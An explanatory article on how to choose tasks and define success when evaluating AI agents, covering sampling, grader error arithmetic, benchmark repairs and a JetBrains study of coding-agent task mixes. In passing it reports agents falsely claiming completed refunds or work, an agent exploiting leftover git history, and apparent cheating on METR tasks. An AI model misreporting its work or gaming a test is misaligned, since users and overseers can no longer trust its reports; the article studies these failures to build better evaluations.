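# Choosing the tasks and defining success in an evaluation of an AI agent

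## What an evaluation of an AI agent has to decide

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions in other software, usually many in a row. The model reads a request and calls a tool, which might search a database, edit a file or send a message. It uses the result to choose its next call, and continues until it stops and reports back. Companies use agents to fix bugs in code, answer customers and prepare spreadsheets. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, splits an agent into the model, which proposes actions, and the harness, the surrounding software that carries them out and feeds the results back. An agent's score depends on both parts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 programming tasks in one harness and 34.9% of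 the same tasks in another.

An evaluation gives an agent a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Somebody first has to choose the tasks and define what counts as completing them. Defining success is easy in a multiple-choice exam, since each question has one right answer. Agents are harder to evaluate because real requests are varied and often vague, and two agents can satisfy a customer in quite different ways. A mistake in either decision affects the score, but nobody can detect it by looking at the score.

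### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer support. A customer writes that a $60 pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund.

A *task* is one test case. It has an instruction (the customer's message and the shop's refund rules), a starting environment (a copy of the shop's database with the order in it) and a success criterion (the database ends up with a 60-dollar refund to the customer's card, and no other order has changed). A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at a task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second trial of the same task may go differently. The *trajectory* is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, here the contents of the database. A *grader* is the code, model or person that turns a trajectory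 or an outcome into a verdict.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same vocabulary and gives an example of a refund task with several graders. Code checks the shop's records for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It also checks the trajectory to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 dollars, and kept the conversation to ten turns or fewer. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

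An agent's last message might read "your refund is done", but that message is part of the trajectory and often doesn't match the outcome. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that confirmed a refund of 686 dollars while the database had no record of it. Advani examined 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Among the failed trials, the closing message claimed success in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail cases, but only 3% of the telecom cases. The telecom share may be lower because the simulated customer there can check the state of things independently, though a single domain is not enough to tell. The problem also occurs in coding. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 work reports from real programming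 sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

Having another language model read the trajectory and judge whether the agent succeeded helps less than one might hope. Advani tried five such judges on the τ²-bench trials, with several prompts each. None achieved an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the judges took confident closing language as a sign of completion. These judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are old by now, and newer ones may do better. Checking the database is still the simpler remedy. Xu and colleagues describe this approach in AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate a phone, which counts a text message as sent only when the phone's message database contains it.

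### Which tasks stand for the work

Choosing tasks is a sampling problem, and survey statisticians have terms for its parts. Statistics Canada's survey guidelines, *Coverage and frames*, define the *target population* as the set of units about which one wants information. For the shop, that is every request customers will send the agent over the coming months. No list of those requests exists, but the shop has last year's support tickets. A list that one can actually draw from, like this one, is a *frame*. The tickets that the evaluator draws and turns into tasks are the *sample*.

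Cases are lost at both steps. A frame of emailed tickets leaves out customers who phoned or gave up, and it includes tickets that do not belong, such as duplicates and complaints about products the shop no longer sells. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compared ten widely used benchmarks (public test sets) with the populations behind them and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they evaluate. These benchmarks tested recommendation, search and knowledge-graph systems, so the percentages do not transfer to agents.

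The arithmetic does transfer. If the frame misses a share W of the population, then

true success rate = (1 − W) × rate on the part kept + W × rate on the part missed.

If an agent handles 90% of emailed requests correctly but would handle only half of phoned requests, which make up 30% of the total, its overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. Testing it only on emailed requests would not reveal this, however many were used. Such a gap may or may not change which of two systems scores higher. When Li recovered the missing part for one benchmark, the order of two models reversed in one of 15 comparisons.

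Drawing the sample at random from the frame also prevents the bias that arises when some cases are more likely to be included than others. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates this bias by including responses that users had rejected about twice as often as other responses, then analyzing the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. An evaluator sampling support tickets has little reason not to draw them at random because, unlike a pollster, the evaluator doesn't depend on people agreeing to answer.

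### What the score is for

How to draw the tasks also depends on what the result is for. An *estimate of success in real use* needs the right *task mix*, the share of each type of request. Suppose 60% of the shop's customers ask where their parcel is, 5% want a refund and 35% want something else, and the agent succeeds on 95%, 50% and 80% of these requests respectively. Its success rate with real customers is 87.5%. A test set with equal numbers of each type would give 75%, unless the evaluator weighted the results by the real shares.

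A *test of one capability* measures how good the agent is at, for example, refunds, however rare refunds may be. *Coverage* matters here instead of the task mix. It is how much of the range of possible refund tasks the set includes, such as gift cards, partial returns and orders outside the return window. The set should also contain refunds the agent should refuse. Anthropic learned with web search that testing only questions that call for a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Its guide recommends starting such a test with tasks the agent struggles with, so that there is room to improve. A pass rate of 30% on a set like that does not predict how well the agent will serve customers.

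A *regression suite* holds tasks that the agent already completes, and the team reruns it after every change to check whether something broke. Its pass rate should be close to 100%. Tasks can move into it from a capability test once the agent has mastered them.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency about its guidance on AI evaluation, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in a set, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the broader universe of questions like them. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a regression suite. A forecast of performance in real use is a claim about generalized accuracy, and only the way the evaluator sampled the tasks can justify it.

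### Which trials count as correct

Among all possible trials of the refund task, some are truly acceptable (set A) and some pass the grader (set G). Ideally the two sets are identical, a property that *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls outcome validity. In practice they overlap only partly. A trial in A but not in G is a *false rejection*, in which the agent did the job but the grader failed it, perhaps because the agent issued the 60 dollars as two refunds of 30. A trial in G but not in A is a *false acceptance*. For example, the agent might have skipped the identity check, and a grader that looks only at the database will pass the trial if that check leaves no trace there.

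Both errors can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published scientific results. According to Anthropic, a researcher then found ambiguous instructions, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. After repairs the score was 95%, but the team also switched to a less restrictive harness, so false rejections do not account for the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite error, false acceptance, in the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A program that returns only empty responses passed 38% of them. Some of the tasks contain a request that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so doing nothing satisfies the grader.

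Someone also has to decide what belongs in A, and people can disagree about it. On one τ²-bench task, Opus 4.5 booked a flight through a loophole in the airline's policy, and the grader failed it. Anthropic considers this solution better for the user than the expected one, but the airline might disagree. A grader therefore works from the *ground truth*, the standard of correctness that the evaluator has fixed for the task, which is only a stand-in for A. Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it.

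One way to write down a standard is to complete the task once and record the steps. This gives a *reference trajectory*, a sequence of actions known to work. For the refund, the agent might look up the order, read the refund policy, check the customer's identity, issue the refund, and send a confirmation. That sequence belongs to A, but so do many others. The first three steps can be done in six different orders, unless the shop's rules prescribe one. The agent might also find the order by its number or by the customer's email address, read the policy once or twice, and ask for a photo of the damage or not. Together these choices give 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 acceptable sequences, without counting differences in how messages are worded. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, has to allow for similar variation in the details of a call, since two searches with different limits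 on the number of results can be equally valid.

Agents use this freedom. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 coding trajectories, ten for each task and configuration, and found that repeated trials of a task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. A grader that requires every step to match the reference trajectory shrinks G to a single member of A and falsely rejects nearly every other correct trial. *DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating trajectories, is motivated by this objection to existing evaluators, and Anthropic calls checking exact tool sequences "too rigid". An evaluator can loosen the matching rules or grade the outcome instead, but a task can also have more than one correct outcome. If the customer would accept either store credit or money back, two final databases are correct. Under the checklist by Zhu and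 colleagues, the ground truth should include every state a successful trial can reach.

A recorded success is still useful because it proves that the task is possible and reveals a bug in any grader that fails it. A *reference solution*, a finished result known to be correct, serves both purposes when the steps do not matter.

### What grading errors do to the score

Let p be the true success rate, a the false rejection rate (the share of correct trials that the grader fails) and b the false acceptance rate (the share of incorrect trials that it passes). The passes then consist of correct trials that survive grading, p(1 − a), and incorrect trials that slip through, (1 − p)b:

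measured pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With p = 0.9, a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the measured success rate is 0.72 + 0.005, or 72.5%, even though the agent actually succeeds 90% of the time.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for graders that are language models, but the algebra is the same for any grader. It follows that the measured rate is too high when p is below b/(a + b) and too low when p is above it. In the example this threshold is 20%, so the grader overstates the success rate of only very weak agents. False rejections therefore matter more as agents improve. At p = 0.9, they lower the score by 18 points, while false acceptances raise it by half a point.

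An evaluator who knows a and b can undo the damage by solving for p:

p = (measured pass rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

Here that is 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.9. To find a and b, people have to grade a sample of trials by hand. For a grader with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 and a measured rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues estimate that a 95% interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 hand-graded examples.

The problem is worse when the error rates differ between two agents, because the evaluation can then rank the worse agent higher. A second agent might have a true success rate of only 80% but work in the way the evaluator expected, so that a is 0.05 for it instead of 0.2. With b still at 0.05, its measured success rate is 77%, which is 4.5 points higher than the better agent's.

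### How much a small sample leaves open

Even with a perfect grader, a different draw of tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. If each of n tasks gets one trial and p is the pass rate, the typical size of the resulting error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

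For a pass rate of 72.5% on 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on each side) runs from about 60% to 85%. With 500 tasks, it runs from about 69% to 76%. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. Sampling from an unrepresentative pool of tasks or using a faulty grader biases the result as much with 5,000 tasks as with 50.

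Running each task more than once reduces only part of the variance in an agent's score. It reduces the variance from chance within each trial, but not the variance from which tasks happened to enter the sample. Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one trial per task, two trials cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. For 50 such tasks, the standard error is 7.1 points with one trial each and 4.5 with ten. Treating the 500 results from ten trials each as independent would wrongly give 2.2. However many trials are run on those 50 tasks, the standard error never falls below 4.1.

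Repeating runs is still worthwhile. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, the gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a gain of two or three points in a single run may be just luck. In a regression suite, the tasks are fixed and nobody is generalizing from them, so enough repetition removes nearly all the random error.

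Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping. Twenty refund tasks written from one template have the same problem. If the agent always passes or fails them together, they provide only as much information as one task.

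## Anthropic's advice: begin with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures

A team writing its first evaluation usually has a working agent, some complaints about it and no test set. Anthropic's January 2026 guide advises such a team to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Many teams put this off because they think they need hundreds of tasks, but waiting makes the job harder. Product requirements translate easily into tests early in a project, but later somebody has to work out from a live system what it was supposed to do.

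The first tasks come from the checks that developers already make by hand before each release. If the agent has users, the bug tracker and support queue supply more. The team ranks these failures by how much they harm users and starts with the worst. For each one, it writes an instruction, a starting environment, the graders and a reference solution that passes every grader. Then it runs the agent and reads the trajectories, because a trial may fail due to an error in the grader. Anthropic followed a similar order in building tests for Claude Code, its coding agent. It first relied on feedback from employees and outside users, then added tests for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and later for broader ones such as over-engineering.

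Suppose a customer of the online shop ordered headphones and a case, reported that the headphones were broken, and got a refund for both. To turn this into a task, the evaluator restores the order to its state before the refund, reuses the customer's message as the instruction, and stores a correct final database with a refund for the headphones alone. The evaluator may not be able to tell from the complaint what the correct database is, because users rarely explain why something failed. Here the evaluator would have to check whether the shop treats the two items as a set.

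Each trial also needs a fresh copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude had an unfair advantage because it could read the git history (a log of file changes) left over from earlier trials.

### Checking that a task is fair

Anthropic requires that two experts would independently agree on the verdict, and asks whether they could pass the task themselves. In the headphones case, one support manager might accept a refund as store credit and another might not. The instruction or the shop's rules then have to specify the kind of refund. Otherwise, part of the score will depend on which manager wrote the grader. Borderline trials are the best ones to show the experts, because agreement on other trials can be high by chance. Two people who each passed 90% of trials at random would agree 82% of the time.

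A reference solution tests both the task and its graders, but it can miss flaws because the person who wrote it usually knows things the agent doesn't. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks that agents carry out through a command line. A task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. The task writer's own solution would be saved there and pass. An expert working only from the instruction might well save the script elsewhere and fail, which would reveal the missing detail. A reference solution also can't show whether the graders accept wrong solutions, so the evaluator needs to test some of those too. An empty response is an easy one to try first, since empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

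Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task in all 100 trials, the task is most often broken. Models vary from one trial to the next, so a task that is merely hard should produce an occasional success. An agent with a 3% chance of success per trial would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But if the grader looks for a file in a location the task doesn't state, every agent that doesn't guess the location will fail.

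The rule is weaker with fewer trials and harder tasks, so zero passes are a good reason to inspect a task but not to delete it. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, runs each of its tasks six times. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all six trials in about a quarter of cases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 2025 model GPT-5 failed every trial on around a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Skilled professionals had completed most of METR's tasks, so the ones GPT-5 never passed were probably not all broken.

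### Testing both directions

Complaints also tend to be about one kind of mistake. Users will notice when an agent gives them last week's weather because it didn't search the web, but they may never report waiting a few extra seconds while it looks up who founded Apple. If an evaluator writes tasks only from complaints about missed searches, an agent can pass the test by searching every time.

Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude.ai, its chat product. Suppose version A searches on 80% of the queries that need a search and 10% of those that don't, while version B searches on 95% and 60%. On a test containing only queries that need a search, A scores 80% and B scores 95%, so the team would ship B. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, A scores 85% and B scores 67.5%. If only one real query in ten needs a search, A behaves correctly on 89% of queries and B on 45.5%.

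The team at Anthropic therefore wrote some cases that call for a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests. It helps to pair cases that look alike. "Who founded Apple?" and "Who runs Apple now?" differ in whether the answer may have changed, so an agent can't get both right just by reacting to the company's name. The evaluator should also report the two pass rates separately, because an average can stay level while one kind of error replaces the other.

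### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

Experienced evaluators also write faulty tasks. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper and asks it to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Both bug fixes and a new harness contributed to Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95%. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives the benchmark team's own account, which separates the two changes. The percentages on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to these counts:

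| Harness and grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code, original grading | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 42 of 44 | 95% |

So 16 of the 23 additional passes came with the new harness, before anyone changed the grading. Kapoor is unsure why the harness helped so much. Anthropic may have tuned the newer Claude models to work well in Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The older Opus 4.1 scored lower in Claude Code (42%) than in CORE-Agent (51%). On a different set of tasks, in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code did not outperform METR's default harness with Opus 4.5.

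The first of three kinds of grading fault was excessive precision, as with the rejected answer of 96.12. According to Kapoor, the team had run every task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of a further run. For three runs, the standard formula gives a range of about five standard deviations on each side of the average. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the standard deviation was zero, so the range shrank to a single point and the grader failed answers that differed only by rounding.

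The second fault was ambiguous instructions, which led the grader to fail valid interpretations. The third was results that nobody could reproduce. Anthropic attributes these to randomness in the tasks, but the one task that Kapoor describes removing relied on a dataset whose download link no longer worked. The team checked eight other answers by hand and marked them correct.

The corrections would probably have raised the old harness's score by less. They produced a net gain of seven passes, so the original grader had rejected about one in six of the 42 correct trials. If it had rejected the same share of CORE-Agent's correct trials and passed no incorrect ones, regrading alone would have raised CORE-Agent's score from 42% to about 51%.

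When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%, so the grader had few chances to reject a correct solution. Some of the grader's faults appeared only when Opus 4.5 solved tasks by correct methods that the team hadn't anticipated. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was adequate for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark and that the rest needed checking by hand. A team that validates its graders with a weak agent will therefore probably need to validate them again when a stronger agent arrives.

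### Tasks that penalized following the instructions

A grader can also contradict the instruction. According to Anthropic, several of METR's tasks asked the agent to optimize something until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models such as Claude lost points for stopping at the stated score, while models that ignored it and kept going did better. An error like this can reverse a ranking, and a reference solution that landed exactly on the stated score would have exposed it.

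Repairs on this scale are normal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision of 170 tasks that removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, almost a third of the set in total. Generally, the descriptions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or agents could easily pass without doing the intended work.

The last of these problems can greatly change a result. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The technology news site eWEEK reported in July 2026 that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted apparent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

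### What a set of failures can measure

Even with perfect graders, tasks drawn from failures cannot be used to estimate the success rate in real use. Suppose the shop's agent handles 90% of requests correctly, and the evaluator writes 50 tasks from the other 10%. The agent scores 0% on them, and a new version then passes 25. If the 50 tasks fairly represent all the failures, the fixes add five points to the real success rate. But if the new version also breaks more than 5.6% of the requests that used to work, customers are worse off overall, and the evaluator can't see this from the 50 tasks. The developers' manual checks of common requests give some protection, so they are worth keeping in the set.

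The 50 tasks are also unlikely to represent all the failures. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems, and ranking the reports by harm skews the selection further. Ranking by harm makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but weighting the results afterwards can't correct the skew, because nobody knows how likely each kind of failure was to be reported.

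Part of an apparent improvement may also be luck. Suppose an agent handles a type of request correctly 70% of the time. If one failure leads to a complaint and the complaint becomes a task, the unchanged agent will still pass that task in 70% of new trials. The evaluator should therefore run the old version on the finished set too, instead of assuming that it would fail every task.

Adding new failures to the set can also lower the score when the agent hasn't changed. If an agent passes 36 of 40 tasks and the team adds ten that it fails, its score drops from 90% to 72%. METR saw a subtler version of this when it expanded its set to 228 tasks. Its estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, using models since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says the process showed how important it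 is to define which tasks to measure.

Tasks based on old failures may also miss what a new model does better. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-step coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work.

A set of 20 to 50 tasks also gives an imprecise pass rate. If an agent passes 50% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin is about 14 points either way, from 36% to 64%. With 20 tasks, it is about 22 points. Anthropic replies that changes made early in an agent's development often have large, obvious effects, which a small set can detect. Large effects do take far fewer tasks to detect. If each version gets its own random sample, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 35% to 65%, at the 5% significance level, needs about 40 tasks per version. Detecting an improvement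 from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 per version.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because the comparison then depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the new version passes six of 50 tasks that the old one failed, and fails none that the old one passed. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If the new version instead gains nine tasks and loses three, the score rises by the same 12 points, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Large gains become rarer once an agent passes most of its tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that mature agents may need larger and harder task sets.

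## JetBrains: measuring what developers ask coding agents to do

To forecast how often an agent will succeed in real use, evaluators need to know the mix of tasks users give it, which a list of complaints can't show. A company whose customers already use an agent can measure this mix from their messages. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) did this at JetBrains, which makes code editors, in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*. Their October 2026 study covers about 14,000 user messages from 4,782 sessions, each a conversation between a developer and a coding agent inside the editor. They compared these messages with SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark built from requested changes to real software projects, and argue that a benchmark should name its intended users and match what those users ask for.

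### Sorting messages into 16 types

A language model, Gemma 4-31B, read each message on its own, along with definitions of 16 task types, and assigned it one type. The types include bug fixes, new features, planning, code review, refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does), execution (running a command or a build) and explaining how the project's code works. If a message contained several requests, the model classified it by the dominant one.

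The researchers built the list from categories that JetBrains already used to analyze its assistant, consolidating them into 16. They then read samples of the model's choices, rewrote the ambiguous definitions, and ran the model again. Some of the definitions are judgment calls. A developer who pastes an error trace and writes nothing else might want a fix or a diagnosis, and JetBrains counts it as a bug fix. That rule could matter, because *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that about 5% of 74,998 messages from other developers were pasted error logs with no other recognizable intent.

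Slinko and colleagues had three models label the same 100 sessions to see how much the labels depend on the choice of model. The three pairs of models agreed on 79.2%, 75.5% and 73.7% of the labels, or 76.1% on average. These figures imply that all three models agreed on between 64% and 74% of the labels.

The 76.1% figure measures agreement between the models, not accuracy, because there were no human labels to compare with. If each message has one right type, at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree, so the three models' average accuracy can be at most about 88%. It could be much lower, since all three might make the same mistake, such as reading "why does this crash?" as a request for a fix.

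Human labels might not have resolved this either. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted 90 developer prompts into a shorter list of types and agreed on 75.6% of them. After the annotators had discussed their disagreements, the best of eleven models matched their final labels on 76 of 100 prompts. Some of the disagreement probably arises because some messages fit more than one type. Tang and colleagues allowed several labels per message and found that about 30% of messages needed more than one. For those messages, a classifier that must choose a single type leaves out at least one label that applies.

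The measured task mix can be right even if some labels are wrong. For example, if the model labels 50 fixes as features and 50 features as fixes, the share of each stays the same. Checking whether the errors cancel would require a hand-labeled sample, and Slinko and colleagues list the lack of one as a limitation.

### What developers asked for

New features make up 54.7% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and bug fixes 39.1%, which leaves 6.2% for everything else. In the JetBrains messages, new features account for 18.9% and bug fixes for 25.9%, so more than half of the messages fall into categories that the benchmark hardly tests. In the longer sessions, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and another 6.1% were questions about how the project's own code works.

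Of the sessions, 50.9% contain a single message, and a third contain three or more. The first message averages 31 words, and later ones 16 to 19. Developers also change the type of request within a session. A developer might request a feature, then ask about existing behavior, then ask for a plan and a review. SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, gives the agent one detailed request and tests the final code.

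The 25.9% and 18.9% probably cover all 4,782 sessions, though Slinko and colleagues never state this outright. They give the figures while discussing the full sample, just before they narrow the analysis to sessions with three or more messages. Excluding the shorter sessions may not change the figures much, because the longer ones hold roughly 10,000 of the 14,000 messages. If fixes and features made up 60% of the messages in short sessions, they would make up about 39% in the longer ones, compared with 44.8% overall.

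The shares are also based on messages rather than sessions or developers, so a developer who sends 20 short messages to get one feature right counts 20 times. This is reasonable if each message will be a test case, but less so if the evaluator wants to know how many developers got what they wanted.

### How the task mix moves a score

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of bug fixes, 60% of new features and 40% of everything else. These success rates are invented, but the shares of each task type are those Slinko and colleagues report.

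| Type of request | Success rate (invented) | Share of SWE-Bench Pro | Share of JetBrains messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 80% | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| New feature | 60% | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Everything else | 40% | 6.2% | 55.2% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **66.6%** | **54.1%** |

The agent is the same in both columns, and only the mix of tasks differs. Almost all of the 12.5-point gap comes from the last type of task, where the agent is weakest.

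The mix can also change which agent looks better. A hypothetical second agent that succeeds on 70% of fixes, 55% of features and 60% of everything else would score 61.2% on the benchmark's mix, more than five points below the first agent. On the JetBrains mix it would score 61.6%, more than seven points above the first agent. This happens with real systems too. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), a test of methods for finding the right instructions for an agent, reports that changing the weights of two kinds of query changed which method came first, even though every method's answers stayed the same.

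### Reweighting, and where it stops working

An evaluator who has results for each type doesn't need a new benchmark to correct the mix. The correction is a weighted average:

estimated success in real use = sum over types of (share in real use × success rate on that type)

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) recommends this adjustment for benchmarks in general, using shares from usage logs or similar records.

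Reweighting a coding benchmark's results to match the JetBrains messages achieves little by itself, because these benchmarks contain so few types of task. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) reports results by type for seven models on 381 tasks taken from SWE-Bench Pro and a related benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 59.4% of the bug fixes and 48.3% of the feature requests. Weighting these two rates by the ratio of fixes to features in SWE-Bench Pro gives 52.9%, and using the ratio in the JetBrains messages raises this by less than two points, to 54.7%. Any large correction would have to come from the other 55.2% of messages, which are neither bug fixes nor feature requests and which these results don't cover.

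Having only a few tasks of a type is also a problem. About 45 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks (6.2%) are neither fixes nor features. Reweighting to the JetBrains mix makes them count for more than half of the score and, with the invented success rates above, raises the standard error from 1.7 points to 4.1. The score would also be misleading if those tasks were mostly refactoring, for example, because success at refactoring would then be used to estimate success at planning and code review.

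An evaluator can't reweight a type with no tasks, because there is no success rate to multiply by the share. If the invented agent had been tested only on fixes and features, its success rate on the JetBrains mix could be anywhere from 32% (if it fails everything else) to 87% (if it succeeds at everything else). When a group has few respondents, pollsters sometimes predict its answers from those of similar groups. An evaluator could try the same, but would have to assume that an agent's skill at fixing bugs predicts its skill at reviewing somebody else's code.

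Reweighting also assumes that the tasks within a type resemble the real requests of that type. Kim and colleagues tested whether the wording matches. Of 718 opening requests from real sessions, 88% stated only the problem or the feature wanted, sometimes with incidental details such as a link. Only 7% of benchmark tasks did the same. When they shortened and reworded the 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, success averaged over the seven models fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on features, a drop that reweighting alone would not have revealed.

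### Other developers, other mixes

JetBrains has not released its raw sessions, so most evaluators can't use them. Three public collections, SpecStory, DataClaw and SWE-chat, might serve instead. Slinko and colleagues ran the same classifier on 1,000 sessions from each and looked at those with three or more messages. SpecStory was closest to the JetBrains sessions but had more planning. Execution and short operational messages dominated in DataClaw, while execution and planning dominated in SWE-chat. The comparison rests mainly on diagrams, so it is better evidence that the collections differ than of how much they differ.

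How each collection was gathered probably explains part of this. SpecStory is a tool that saves a developer's chats as files in the project, and researchers collect the ones that end up in public. Tang and colleagues found that 67.3% of the projects had a single contributor and that half had no more than 15 commits (saved changes), so many were small and new. Users donated the sessions in DataClaw. SWE-chat contains sessions from developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire.io and agreed to publish the logs. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own project. If a developer gives up and discards everything the agent did, the session never reaches the collection, which makes agents look more successful than they are. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found no projects that appear in both SpecStory and SWE-chat.

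The measured shares depend on the list of request types as well as on whose requests are sorted. Baumann and colleagues sorted the SWE-chat prompts and found that the most common specific request was to understand existing code (18.2%), followed by version control (12.6%), new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%). Their list has no type for planning or for running commands, the two types that dominate when the JetBrains classifier sorts SWE-chat sessions. They had to put such requests in other categories, and they labeled 31.5% of all prompts "other". An evaluator therefore can't combine shares from one study with success rates from another unless both used the same definitions.

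Mixes also go out of date. SWE-chat more than tripled between April and September 2026, and the share of its sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Over roughly the same months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Slinko and colleagues sensibly recommend that a benchmark state the date of the measurements it matches.

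### Reshaping a benchmark to match

Writing a new benchmark for every group of users would be expensive. Slinko and colleagues propose SWE-TaskFlow, a method that keeps the code and tests of an existing benchmark and changes only the conversation. A language model splits each request into three consecutive messages without adding or dropping a requirement. This worked for 700 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The method then adds up to three questions about how the code works. Each question has a hidden reference answer and a script that shows the answer can be found in a clean copy of the project.

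To measure how close the result comes to real use, they compare three distributions: session lengths, task types, and transitions from one type to the next. For each they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. If P is the share of each item in real use, Q its share in the benchmark and M the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

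This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common, so 1 − JSD measures similarity. The alignment score is the geometric mean of the three similarities, multiplied by 100:

alignment = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_transition)^(1/3)

Similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 multiply to 0.216, whose cube root is 0.6, so the score is 60. An ordinary average would give 63. The geometric mean penalizes a benchmark for being weak on one component, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

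The similarities are hard to interpret on their own. For the three-way mix in the table above, SWE-Bench Pro and the JetBrains messages have a seemingly high similarity of 0.76, but the same difference in mix changed the invented agent's score by 12.5 points. The alignment score doesn't account for how well agents do on each type, so an evaluator can't use it to determine which mismatches matter.

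The score also depends heavily on which sessions count as real use. Slinko and colleagues match their benchmark to sessions with three or more messages, since they are interested in longer interactions. Against those sessions, the original SWE-Bench Pro, which has one message per task, has a length similarity and an alignment score of zero. But half of all JetBrains sessions have just one message. Measured against all sessions, the original benchmark would have a length similarity of about 0.70. A benchmark that perfectly matched the lengths of the longer sessions, and had no shorter ones, would reach only 0.54.

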